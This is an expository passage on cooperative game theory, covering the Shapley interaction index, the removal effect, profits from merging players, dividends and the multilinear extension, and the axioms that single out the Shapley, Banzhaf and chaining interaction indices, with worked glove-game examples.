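Some authors prefer to measure interaction by the removal effect. Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, proposed the Intersection Shapley value, which for two players is the removal effect. The related Union Shapley value removes the players one by one and adds up each player's Shapley value just before removal. For players i and j, it is φ_i in the full game plus φ_j in the game without i. The two measures add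 up to φ_i + φ_j, just as the areas of the union and intersection of two circles add up to the sum of the circles' areas.

Kępczyński and Skibski proved that, within the families of measures they study, no other extension of the Shapley value splits the sum for a pair in this way. The pair index does not split it this way, so the removal effect is the better choice for measuring how much of two players' credit they owe to each other. The picture of overlapping circles has limits, because the overlap can be negative. For players 1 and 2 of the glove game, the union is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, twice the sum of their values, so the overlap is −1/3.

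Hausken and Mohr proposed a measure that Aleandri and Dall'Aglio describe as an alternative to the pair index. It multiplies each removal weight by 1/(t + 2) + 1/(t + 3) + … + 1/n to get the value of one player to another. A player's values to the other players and to themselves add up to the player's Shapley value. In the glove game, player 1's value is 5/36 to player 3, −1/9 to player 2 and 5/36 to player 1, which add up to player 1's Shapley value of 1/6.

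### Balanced contributions

The removal effect is symmetric, as its formula shows: the weights depend only on the size of T, and the second difference is the same for both players. In terms of values,

φ_i − φ_i without j = φ_j − φ_j without i.

In the glove game, player 1's Shapley value would fall by 1/6 if player 3 left, and player 3's would fall by 1/6 if player 1 left, although player 3's value is four times player 1's.

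This equation is older than the interaction index. In *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), Myerson studied how payoffs depend on which groups of players hold planning conferences. He called an allocation rule fair if every conference benefits all its members equally, and proved that exactly one such rule exists. That rule satisfies a balanced contributions formula, which for the Shapley value is the equation above.

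Together with efficiency, balanced contributions determine the Shapley value completely. To see this, add up the removal effects of player i with every other player j. By balanced contributions, the total equals the change in everyone else's value when i joins. By efficiency, the others share v(N) − φ_i when i is present and v(N without i) when i is absent. Hence

sum of i's removal effects = v(N) − v(N without i) − φ_i.

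Each removal effect is φ_i minus a value from a game with one player fewer, so we can solve for φ_i:

φ_i = [v(N) − v(N without i) + the sum over j of φ_i without j] / n.

In a one-player game, the player's Shapley value is their own worth. The equation then gives the values in two-player games, then three-player games, and so on. In the glove game, player 3's value is (1 − 0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, and player 1's value is (1 − 1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/6.

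From the previous section, player i's pair indices add up to what i adds to all the others minus what i is worth alone. This total splits into the sum of the removal effects, which is what i adds to all the others minus φ_i, and the sum of the gains from certain presence, which is φ_i − v(i). For player 1 the two sums are −1/6 and 1/6, so the pair indices add up to 0.

Values other than the Shapley value also satisfy the balanced contributions equation. Kępczyński and Skibski proved that the equation holds for every semivalue, a class that also includes the Banzhaf value, as long as adding a player who contributes nothing leaves the other players' values unchanged. They also proved that it holds exactly when a group's members can leave the game in any order without changing the sum of the values they have on leaving.

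The game theorist André Casajus used the removal effect to characterize the Shapley value in 2021. Casajus and Takeng summarize the theorem, which relies on efficiency and two other conditions:

- **Second-order symmetry:** if the presence of i and the presence of j change a third player's marginal contributions equally, then the departure of i and the departure of j change that player's value equally.
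- **Second-order marginality:** the effect of i's departure on j's value depends only on how i changes j's marginal contributions, that is, on the second differences of i and j.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, second-order symmetry and second-order marginality. This theorem is a second-order counterpart to Young's, which requires a player's value to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Second-order marginality implies Young's condition, and efficiency and second-order symmetry together imply ordinary symmetry, so the result follows from Young's theorem. Efficiency is essential because the Banzhaf value satisfies the other two conditions.

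### Should players with a negative index stay apart?

Two players with a negative index can still gain by merging before the game starts, as voters 3 and 4 do in the five-voter example in the previous section. Grabisch and Roubens's advice to stay apart, which they gave for pairs worth less together than separately, therefore does not apply to every pair with a negative index.

The same is true of players 1 and 2 of the glove game, whose index is −1/2. Their separate values add up to 1/3, but their value as a merged player is 1/2, so they gain 1/6 by merging and player 3 loses 1/6. The next table gives the same comparison for other pairs.

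| Pair | Pair index | Sum of the two values | Value of the merged player | Profit from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove game, 1 and 2 | −1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Glove game, 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Three-player majority | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three players necessary | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Any one player enough | −1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |

The sign of the index doesn't determine whether merging is profitable. Derks and Tijs examined when it is profitable in *On merge properties of the Shapley value* (2000), and Aleandri and Dall'Aglio credit them with using the profit itself as an index.

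The earlier identities explain the pattern. The merged player's value is φ_i without j plus φ_j without i plus I_ij. In the full game, each player's value is the value without the partner plus the removal effect. Taking the two players' values away from the merged player's leaves

profit from merging = I_ij − 2 × removal effect.

For players 1 and 2 this is −1/2 + 2/3 = 1/6, and for players 1 and 3 it is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. In the five-voter example, the removal effect of voters 3 and 4 is −1/4, which accounts for their gain in the same way: −1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6.

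Putting in the weights, the profit is the sum over T of

w(T) × [(n − 2 − 2t)/n] × second difference of i and j at T.

The factor in brackets is positive for coalitions with fewer than half of the other n − 2 players, zero at exactly half and negative above that. The weights add up to 0, so the profit is zero if the second difference is the same at every coalition. The profit is positive if the second difference is larger at small coalitions than at large ones. With three players, the profit is the second difference without the third player minus the second difference with that player, divided by 6.

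In the unanimity game on a group of g players that includes i and j, these two together get 2/g as separate players and 1/(g − 1) when merged, because the merged player counts as one of g − 1. If g is 2, both amounts are 1 and merging changes nothing. If g is 3, merging lowers their total from 2/3 to 1/2, and it also lowers the total for every larger group. If the group contains only one of the two players, the merged player gets the same share that player got before.

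Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games and the Shapley value is linear, so the profit from merging two players depends only on the weights of groups that contain both players and at least one more. The glove game is the unanimity game on {1, 3}, plus the one on {2, 3}, minus the one on all three players. In the unanimity game on all three, any pair that merges loses 1/6. That game has weight −1 in the glove game, so every pair there gains 1/6 by merging. The pair index also includes the weight of the pair itself, which has no effect on the profit.

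In some games, a coalition's worth comes only from pairs of its members. Kępczyński and Skibski consider a network with weighted links, where a coalition is worth the total weight of the links among its members. The pair index of two linked players is the weight of their link, but if they merge, their Shapley value is exactly the sum of their separate values.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, showed that, in general, merging is profitable when other players reduce the complementarity of the two who merge, and unprofitable when other players increase it. The third difference measures this effect. It is the change in the second difference of i and j when another player k joins T. If third differences are never positive, the second difference never rises as coalitions grow, and the profit from merging is at least 0. In the glove game, player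 3's arrival lowers the second difference of players 1 and 2 from 0 to −1, and player 2's arrival lowers that of players 1 and 3 from 1 to 0. In the game where all three players are necessary, the third player's arrival raises the second difference of the other two from 0 to 1, and merging is unprofitable.

Segal also explained the profit from a merger by dividing the merger into two contracts. Exclusion lets i keep j's resource from the others without using it, and inclusion lets i use the resource without keeping it from them. In a conference version of the paper, Segal (2000) explained that exclusion delays j's contribution until i arrives, inclusion brings it forward to i's arrival, and the profit from merging is the sum of the profits from the two contracts.

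In the glove game, the whole profit for players 1 and 2 comes from exclusion. Suppose that player 1 controls player 2's glove and that the order is 2, 3, 1. Without a contract, player 3 pairs up with player 2's glove and takes the dollar. With exclusion, player 3 can't use that glove until player 1 arrives, so the merged pair gets the dollar. The pair's payoff is the same in every other order, so the profit is 1 in one order out of six. Two suppliers of the same good can gain by agreeing to withhold it because they are substitutes.

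Merging can raise or lower two players' combined Shapley value even in a convex game, where no second difference is negative. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) give an example of each in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*. In the first, coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each player's value is 9/4, so two players have 9/2 separately and 14/3 merged, a gain of 1/6. In the second, coalitions of one, two and three players are worth 1, 2 and a, where a is greater than 3. Two players have 2a/3 separately and (a + 1)/2 merged, a loss of (a − 3)/6. If a is 6, the pair index is 3/2, but merging lowers their combined value from 4 to 3.5.

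Knudsen and Østerdal trace losses of this kind to John Harsanyi, who described a joint-bargaining paradox in which two players tend to weaken their position by forming a single bargaining unit. This also happens in the game where all three players are necessary. Under an equal split, two players together receive two thirds of the total if they stay separate, but only half if they merge.

Some rules for dividing the total do remove the incentive. The Banzhaf value of a merged player always equals the sum of the two separate Banzhaf values. Casajus and Takeng recall that Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that no other rule has this property and also gives two-player games their standard solution, in which each player gets their own worth plus half of the surplus. However, Banzhaf values need not add up to v(N). Knudsen and Østerdal proved that no rule that divides exactly v(N) and ignores the players'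 names can be neutral to merging in every game, even if only convex games are considered.

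## The index computed from dividends and from an integral

Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and those weights determine whether two players gain by merging. They also give the pair index directly, often with much less arithmetic than averaging over coalitions.

### Dividends

The weight of the unanimity game on a group T is the group's dividend, written m(T). It is the part of T's worth that its smaller subgroups do not already account for:

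m(T) = v(T) − the sum of m(S) over all smaller groups S inside T.

A single player's dividend is the player's own worth, and a pair's dividend is v(ij) − v(i) − v(j). The dividends of larger groups can then be computed in order of size. The name "dividend" comes from John Harsanyi's bargaining models of around 1960. In combinatorics, the same numbers are called the Möbius transform.

In the glove game, every single player has a dividend of 0, and so does the pair of left-glove owners. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have a dividend of 1. A coalition's worth is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it, including the coalition itself. The three players together are worth 1, but the pairs' dividends already add up to 2, so m(123) = 1 − 2 = −1. The negative dividend corrects a double count, because player 3's glove can't be in two pairs at once.

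The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group, as Casajus and Huettner (2017), in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, recall:

φ_i = Σ over groups T containing i of m(T)/t.

Player 1 gets half of the dividend of {1, 3} and a third of the dividend of all three players, which comes to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Player 3 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

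The second difference of i and j at a coalition T is the sum of the dividends of all groups made up of i, j and any members of T. When T is empty, it is just m(ij). Adding a player k to T adds the dividends of the groups that contain i, j and k, along with any members of T.

### The pair counts as one player

The corresponding formula for the pair index is

I_ij = Σ over groups T containing both i and j of m(T)/(t − 1).

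Because the index is linear, it is enough to prove this for the unanimity game on a group T of t players. If i or j is outside T, that player never adds anything, so the second differences for i and j are all 0. If both are in T, we compare i's Shapley value with and without j. When j is always present, the other t − 1 members of T are still needed, and each gets 1/(t − 1). When j never takes part, every coalition is worth 0 and i gets 0, so the difference is 1/(t − 1).

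Fujimoto and colleagues explain the denominator by treating i and j as a single representative. The group T then has t − 1 members instead of t, and the coefficient is the representative's equal share. If the members arrive in random order, with i and j together, the coefficient is also the probability that the pair arrives after the other t − 2 members and so completes the group.

For the glove game,

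I_13 = 1/1 + (−1)/2 = 1/2,

I_12 = 0/1 + (−1)/2 = −1/2.

The rivalry between players 1 and 2 comes entirely from the three-player dividend, since two left gloves have no dividend of their own.

Other measures of how two players affect each other use the same dividends with different coefficients. These are the coefficients for the removal effect and for the Banzhaf interaction index:

| Size t of the group | Pair index, 1/(t − 1) | Removal effect, 1/t | Banzhaf interaction index, 1/2ᵗ⁻² |
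|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/10 | 1/256 |

If player j leaves, every group containing j loses its dividend. For each of these groups that includes player i, i loses its ordinary share, 1/t of the dividend, where t is the number of players in the group. This share is the coefficient of the removal effect.

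The Banzhaf index gives little weight to effects that appear only in large groups. If ten players are all needed to achieve anything, two of them make a difference only when the other eight are all present. The Banzhaf index gives this case a weight of 1/256, because it weights all 256 coalitions of the other eight equally. The pair index gives it a weight of 1/9, because a pair that arrives together at a random position comes last one time in nine.

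The pair index and the removal effect both give gradually less weight to the dividends of larger groups, but the removal effect's weights fall more slowly. The pair index's coefficient is twice that of the removal effect for a group of two, and only a ninth larger for a group of ten. In the earlier three-player game where the two measures have opposite signs, each pair has a dividend of 3 and the group of three has a dividend of −5, so the pair index is 3 − 5/2 = 1/2 and the removal effect is 3/2 − 5/3 = −1/6.

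### The multilinear extension

Suppose that each player i joins independently with probability x_i. The expected worth of the coalition that forms is a function of these n probabilities, which Owen named the multilinear extension of the game:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ over coalitions S of v(S) × the probability that exactly the members of S join.

If every probability is 0 or 1, only one coalition can form and f equals its worth, so f extends the game from the corners of a cube to its interior. Dividends make the function much shorter. A group T adds its dividend whenever all its members have joined, and the probability of that is the product of their x's. Hence f is the sum of the dividends, each multiplied by the corresponding product. For the glove game,

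f = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

The function is linear in each x_i separately, so its derivative with respect to x_i is its value when i certainly joins minus its value when i certainly stays out, which is i's expected marginal contribution. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses Owen's theorem that i's Shapley value is the integral of this derivative along the cube's main diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal.

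Differentiating once more, with respect to x_j, gives the expected second difference of i and j. On the diagonal everyone else joins with the same probability p, and we can write the result as D_ij(p). A group T that contains both players contributes m(T) × pᵗ⁻², since its other t − 2 members are all present with probability pᵗ⁻². The integral of pᵗ⁻² from 0 to 1 is 1/(t − 1), so by the dividend formula

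I_ij = ∫₀¹ D_ij(p) dp.

In the glove game, the second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₃ is 1 − x₂, and with respect to x₁ and x₂ it is −x₃. On the diagonal these become 1 − p and −p, which integrate to 1/2 and −1/2.

The integral averages over the probability p that each other player is present, with equal weight on every p from 0 to 1. At p = 0 the pair is alone, and at p = 1 everyone else is there. To see why the weights are equal, suppose each player arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, so that all orders are equally likely, and i and j arrive together. The pair is equally likely to arrive at any moment p, and each of the others is already there with probability p.

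| Game and pair | D(p) | Nobody else, p = 0 | Midpoint, p = 1/2 | Everybody else, p = 1 | Average, the pair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove game, 1 and 3 | 1 − p | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Glove game, 1 and 2 | −p | 0 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Three-player majority | 1 − 2p | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Two left and two right gloves, one of each | 1 − 2p + 2p² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two left and two right gloves, both left | −2p + 2p² | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/3 |

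The value at the midpoint is the Banzhaf interaction index. Grabisch and Roubens proved this for groups of any size, and the result for single players goes back to Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*. With three players the midpoint and the average always agree, because D(p) is a straight line. They differ in the game with four gloves. Adding the second right glove leaves the Banzhaf index of the two left-glove owners at −1/2 but changes their pair index from −1/2 to −1/3, because the average also includes the ends of the diagonal, where the two do not compete.

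The removal effect is the integral of p · D_ij(p), where the factor p is the probability that j is already there when i arrives at moment p. For players 1 and 3 of the glove game, this is the integral of p(1 − p), which equals 1/6, the amount that each loses if the other leaves. Multiplying D_ij(p) by 1 − p instead gives the gain from certain presence, which is 1/3 for this pair.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved more generally that an index can be written as an average of D_ij(p) over some probability distribution on p. This holds for any index that satisfies their other axioms and averages second differences with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and depend only on coalition sizes. One example is the chaining interaction index of Marichal and Roubens. For a pair, its distribution has density 2p, so the index is twice the removal effect.

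D_ij(p) is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2, so its values at n − 1 different points determine it completely, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses this to compute the integral exactly. But each value is an expectation over all coalitions of the other players, so the formula does not by itself make the index fast to compute.

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, found a second integral for the same index. It starts from the Lovász extension, which multiplies each coalition's dividend by the smallest of its members' x's instead of by their product. The pair index is the average of the second difference of this function over the whole cube, not just its diagonal. The coefficients agree because the smallest of t − 2 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/(t − 1).

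### What the indices reveal about the game

Suppose that no group of three or more players has a dividend. Then the only group that counts toward I_ij is the pair itself, so I_ij = m(ij). The second difference of i and j is the same at every coalition, and it makes no difference how an index weights the coalitions. The Shapley value also simplifies, because i gets their own worth and half of the dividend of each pair they belong to:

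φ_i = v(i) + 1/2 × the sum of i's pair indices.

The values and pair indices then determine the whole game. Kępczyński and Skibski give an example with three players whose Shapley values are 12, 6 and 12. The pair indices are 6 for players 1 and 2, 16 for players 1 and 3, and 0 for players 2 and 3. Subtracting half of each player's pair indices from that player's value gives single-player worths of 12 − 3 − 8 = 1 for player 1, 6 − 3 = 3 for player 2 and 12 − 8 = 4 for player 3. Players 1 and 3 together are worth 1 + 4 + 16 = 21, and all three are worth 1 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 16 = 30.

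Such a game needs only n(n + 1)/2 numbers, one for each player and one for each pair. With ten players that is 55 instead of 1,023, which is one reason analysts use these games to model decisions with several criteria.

If larger groups do have dividends, values and pair indices are not enough. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, set out the matrix that converts the indices of a three-player game back into worths. One of its columns is itself a game, in which each single player is worth 1/6, each pair −1/6 and all three together 0. All its Shapley values and all its pair indices are 0. Adding it to any three-player game therefore changes the worths but none of the values or pair indices. Here it is added to the glove game:

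| Coalition | Glove game | Glove game plus the extra game |
|---|---|---|
| Any one player | 0 | 1/6 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | −1/6 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1 | 5/6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

Both games have Shapley values 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 and pair indices −1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so these six numbers don't determine whether a single glove is worth 0 or 1/6. The game in the last column is the only one with these values and indices in which the group of three has no dividend. Applying the formula for pairs-only games to the glove game's numbers would therefore wrongly give the game in the last column.

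The missing information is in the indices for larger groups. For a group S with s members, the general formula is

I(S) = Σ over groups T containing S of m(T)/(t − s + 1).

With s = 1 this is the Shapley value, and with s = 2 it is the pair index. The integral generalizes in the same way, by differentiating f once for each member of S and integrating along the diagonal.

We can recover the game from the indices of all groups by working down from the largest. Only the grand coalition contains all the players, so I(N) = m(N). For a group S with one member fewer, I(S) = m(S) + m(N)/2, which gives m(S), and we continue in this way down to single players. In the glove game the index of all three players is −1, so m(123) = −1. The dividend of {1, 3} is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the dividend of {1, 2} is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0.

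Grabisch and colleagues also give a formula that does this in one step. Its coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on, a sequence that appears in many formulas for sums. For a single player it reads

v(i) = φ_i − 1/2 × (i's pair indices) + 1/6 × (i's indices in groups of three) − 1/30 × (i's indices in groups of five) + …,

where each bracket stands for a sum, and groups of four drop out because their coefficient is 0. For player 1 of the glove game, the pair indices −1/2 and 1/2 cancel, and the group of three contributes −1/6. This leaves 1/6 − 0 − 1/6 = 0, the worth of a single left glove.

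## The axioms that single out the index

The case for the Shapley weights in the pair index rests on axioms. The fact that a game can be reconstructed from the indices of all its groups does not justify these weights, since Fujimoto and colleagues showed that the Banzhaf and chaining interaction indices, which use other weights, allow the same reconstruction. Grabisch and Roubens introduced their axioms one at a time, so we can see which rules each one excludes.

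### From any rule to a sum of second differences

At the start, an interaction index for players i and j is any rule that gives the pair a number in every game. The first axiom is linearity, now required of the index as well as of single-player values. The index must then be a weighted sum of worths,

I_ij = Σ over S of a(S) × v(S),

where S runs over all the nonempty coalitions and the constants a(S) can be any numbers. With three players there are seven constants for each pair.

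The dummy axiom rules out most candidate indices. A dummy player adds the same amount to every coalition. Grabisch and Roubens keep the requirement that the player's value equal that amount, and add that the player's interaction with every other player must be 0.

With three players, player 1 is a dummy in the unanimity game on {2, 3} because player 1 adds nothing to any coalition. Only {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} are worth 1 in this game, so the index of players 1 and 2 is a(23) + a(123). The dummy axiom makes this sum 0, so a(23) = −a(123).

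Player 1 is also a dummy in the unanimity game on {3}, where four coalitions are worth 1. This gives

a(3) + a(13) + a(23) + a(123) = 0.

The last two constants cancel, as we have just seen, so a(3) = −a(13). The unanimity game on {2} gives a(2) = −a(12) in the same way. Whenever player 1 joins a coalition, the constant changes sign. The same argument with player 2 as the dummy shows that the constant also changes sign when player 2 joins. If we write p for a(12) and q for a(123), all seven constants are p, −p, q or −q, and

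I_12 = p × [v(12) − v(1) − v(2)] + q × [v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3)].

The brackets are the second differences of players 1 and 2 without player 3 and with player 3. In larger games, the cancellation starts with the unanimity game on everyone except i and continues through smaller groups. It leaves a sum with one term for each coalition T that contains neither i nor j, and that term is a constant times the second difference of i and j at T.

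The third axiom is symmetry, under which renaming the players changes the labels on the indices but not their values. To apply it, Grabisch and Roubens use a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and at least one more player, and 0 otherwise. If i and j are outside T, their second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 at T and 0 at every other coalition, so their index is minus the weight of T. Replacing T with another coalition of the same size only renames players, so the two coalitions have equal weights. Renaming i and j shows that all pairs share the same weights.

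For a game with ten players, which has 45 pairs, the axioms reduce the number of free constants as follows.

| Axioms | Constants for one pair | Constants for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 1,023 | 46,035 |
| Linearity and dummy player | 256 | 11,520 |
| Linearity, dummy player and symmetry | 9 | 9 |

The three axioms leave nine constants free, so they don't define a single index. They don't even set its scale, since doubling every weight violates none of them. In the glove game, they give I_13 = p and I_12 = −q but don't determine p or q. The pair index has p = q = 1/2, and the removal effect has p = 1/6 and q = 1/3. Kępczyński and Skibski found that the pair index, the removal effect and double the removal effect all satisfy these axioms, as well as the condition that the index not be negative when no dividend is negative.

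### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens fixed the remaining weights by linking interaction to the value of single players. They proposed two versions of the link, both called the recursive axiom. For two players they are

I_ij = φ_[ij] − φ_i without j − φ_j without i,

I_ij = φ_i in the presence of j − φ_i without j.

The pair index has both properties, as shown earlier. Conversely, for any value φ that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry, the equations determine the corresponding index.

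The two versions agree because all the games involved have n − 1 players, so the value uses the same weight p_t for a coalition T of t players in each of them. Subtracting φ_j without i from the merged player's value gives

Σ over T of p_t × [v(T with i and j) − v(T)] − Σ over T of p_t × [v(T with j) − v(T)]

= Σ over T of p_t × [v(T with i and j) − v(T with j)].

The result is φ_i in the presence of j. Subtracting φ_i without j from both sides turns one version into the other.

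For larger groups, the merged-player version takes the merged player's value and subtracts the indices of all the smaller groups, each computed in a game without the larger group's other members. In the other version, the index of a group containing j is the index of the remaining members when j is always present, minus their index when j is absent. Both versions lead to an alternating sum of merged players' values. For the group of all three players in the glove game, the sum starts with the merged player's value of 1. It then subtracts the value of each merged pair in a game without the third player, which is 0 for players 1 and 2 and 1 for each of the other two pairs. Adding the three single-player worths, which are all 0, gives 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The other version gives the same result, since the index of players 1 and 2 is −1 when player 3 is always present and 0 when player 3 is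 absent, and −1 − 0 = −1.

So the weights of a pair in a game with n players are the weights of a single player in a game with n − 1 players. If we choose the Shapley value, the pair index in a four-player game has weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2, the same as a single player's weights in a three-player game. For a group of s players, the weights come from the value in a game with n − s + 1 players, since the group counts as one player.

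According to a 1999 uniqueness theorem, the Shapley interaction index is the only index that equals the Shapley value for single players and satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and either version of the recursive axiom. Replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is unique in the same sense.

### Was the axiom built to produce the answer?

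Fujimoto and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is technical and "tailor-made". They point out that it determines the index of every larger group from the single-player values, so the other axioms are needed only to determine those values. The theorem's step-by-step reduction from 1,023 constants to nine is unnecessary, because the recursive axiom would give the same pair index without it.

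Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) make a related criticism in *Faith-Shap*. They find the recursive axiom less natural than Shapley's axioms because it extends uniqueness from single players to groups, while Shapley's axioms restrict the values directly in certain kinds of game, for example by giving a player who adds nothing a value of 0. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, report the same complaint, that the axiom exists only to make the index unique.

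The criticism doesn't affect the proof, but it weakens the theorem as an argument for the index. The recursive axiom has a clear meaning for two players, since it measures how much player i's value changes when player j goes from certainly absent to certainly present. But one could just as well compare the game without j to the full game, where j arrives at a random time. An axiom based on that comparison would single out the removal effect, and the proof would be equally short. The recursive axiom gives no reason to prefer certain presence to random arrival.

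The axiom is useful in practice, however, because it can produce an interaction index wherever a value for single players already exists. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) uses this approach for games in which each player can take part at several levels, not just join or stay out.

### Partnerships instead of recursion

In 2006, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom with a condition on players who are useful only together. A group P is a partnership if adding some but not all of its members to a coalition of players outside P never changes the coalition's worth. Two people who each hold one of the two keys needed to open a safe are a partnership if they have nothing else to contribute.

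No pair in the glove game is a partnership, but a modified game has one. Suppose player 3's right glove is in a box with two locks, and player 3 has one key and a new player 4 has the other. A coalition can now sell a pair of gloves only if it has both keys and at least one left glove. Players 3 and 4 are a partnership, and merging them gives the original glove game with the merged player in place of player 3.

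The condition, called reduced-partnership consistency, is that the interaction index of a partnership equal the value of the merged player. The reason lies in the second difference. If i and j are partners, v(T with i) and v(T with j) both equal v(T), so their second difference is

v(T with i and j) − v(T),

which is exactly what the merged player adds to T. The pair's interaction and the merged player's value are then averages of the same numbers, and the condition makes the averages equal.

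Players 3 and 4 have a second difference of 0 if nobody else is present and 1 if player 1, player 2 or both are. The four-player weights of the pair index give an average of 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. This equals player 3's Shapley value in the original glove game, as the condition requires.

The condition determines the weights, as unanimity games show. In the unanimity game on all the players, i and j are partners, and the merged player contributes 1 only when everyone else is present. The weight of that coalition must therefore be the same for the pair as for a single player in a game with n − 1 players. In the unanimity game on everyone except one outsider, the merged player contributes 1 to two coalitions, one with the outsider and one without. The weights of the larger coalition already match, so those of the smaller one must match too. Leaving out more outsiders one at a time matches the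 remaining weights and gives the same rule as the recursive axiom.

The resulting theorem states that the Shapley interaction index is the only index that satisfies reduced-partnership consistency together with these axioms:

- **Additivity:** the index of a sum of two games is the sum of their indices.
- **Monotonicity:** a single player's value is not negative if no player ever lowers the worth of a coalition. For a pair, the index is not negative if the game is convex, and a similar condition applies to larger groups.
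- **Dummy player and symmetry:** these are the axioms of Grabisch and Roubens.
- **Efficiency:** the values of the single players add up to v(N).

The list omits linearity because additivity and monotonicity together imply it. The monotonicity condition for pairs also excludes negative weights. Among the 1999 axioms, only the recursive axiom fixed the scale of the index. Here the simplest partnership fixes it. In the unanimity game on {i, j}, the merged player's value is 1, so the pair's index is 1 and its weights must add up to 1.

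The new condition is easier to accept than the recursive axiom because it concerns only games in which the two players are inseparable. Linearity then extends the result to all other games. But Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the two conditions are equivalent for any index that is linear and symmetric and satisfies a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships. The new condition therefore gives a better reason for the same weights, and other views of what a partnership's interaction should be are still possible.

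### The Banzhaf and chaining interaction indices

The main alternatives to the pair index are the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all coalitions of the other players equally, and the chaining interaction index. Marichal and Roubens defined the chaining index in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*. They consider every order in which the n players can join a coalition one at a time. For each order, they take the second difference of i and j at the coalition of other players present when the later of the two joins, and they average over all n! orders. A coalition of t other players then has the weight 2(t + 1)!(n − t − 2)!/n!.

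With four players, there are four coalitions of players other than i and j, and their weights are as follows.

| Size of the coalition | Number of coalitions | Weight of each, pair index | Weight of each, Banzhaf | Weight of each, chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With four players, the chaining index gives half of its weight to the coalition of both other players, because one of the pair arrives last in half of all orders. The Shapley interaction index gives that coalition one third, because i and j arrive together and are equally likely to come before, between or after the other two.

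This difference can change the sign of the index. In the three-player majority game, a pair's second difference is 1 without the third player and −1 with that player, so the pair index and the Banzhaf interaction index are both 0. The chaining index is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, a negative value that indicates the players are substitutes.

The Banzhaf interaction index replaces efficiency with 2-efficiency, the Banzhaf value's property that merging two players i and j leaves their total value unchanged. Only a value that weights all coalitions equally has this property. For a coalition T of t other players, the coefficient of v(T with i) in the sum of the two players' values is the weight for coalitions of size t minus the weight for size t + 1. The merged player's value doesn't contain v(T with i), so the two weights must be equal. Comparing the coefficients of v(T with i and j) then shows that the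 weight halves with each player added to the game.

Grabisch and Roubens also characterized the Banzhaf interaction index without the recursive axiom, by extending 2-efficiency to interactions. If two players merge, the merged player's index with a third player must be the sum of their separate indices with that player. They also need a condition for the smallest case. For a pair, the index must be v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) when nobody else is in the game. The pair index does not meet the merger requirement. In the game with two left and two right gloves, if the owners of the left gloves merge, their index with one of the owners of a right glove is 1 by either measure. Before the merger, their separate Banzhaf interaction indices with that owner are 1/2 each and add up to 1, but their pair indices are 2/3 each and add up to 4/3.

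For the chaining index, Fujimoto and colleagues used a different condition on partnerships, called partnership allocation, which requires a partnership's index to be a multiple of any one member's value. The multiple can depend only on the number of members. For a pair it is 2, because in the unanimity game on two players each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and their index is 1.

In the game with the locked box, the key holders, players 3 and 4, have a Shapley value of 5/12 each. Their chaining index is the sum of these values, 5/6, while their pair index is the value of the merged player, 2/3. The two conditions give different results because the key holders would lose 1/6 by merging. The Banzhaf interaction index meets both conditions, since its value of 3/4 is both the sum of the key holders' Banzhaf values, 3/8 each, and the Banzhaf value of the merged player.

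Fujimoto and colleagues' theorems about these indices fit in a small table. Each cell shows the only index that satisfies additivity, monotonicity, symmetry, the dummy axiom for partnerships, and the axioms in that cell's row and column.

| | Reduced-partnership consistency | Partnership allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Shapley interaction index | Chaining interaction index |
| 2-efficiency | Banzhaf interaction index | Banzhaf interaction index |

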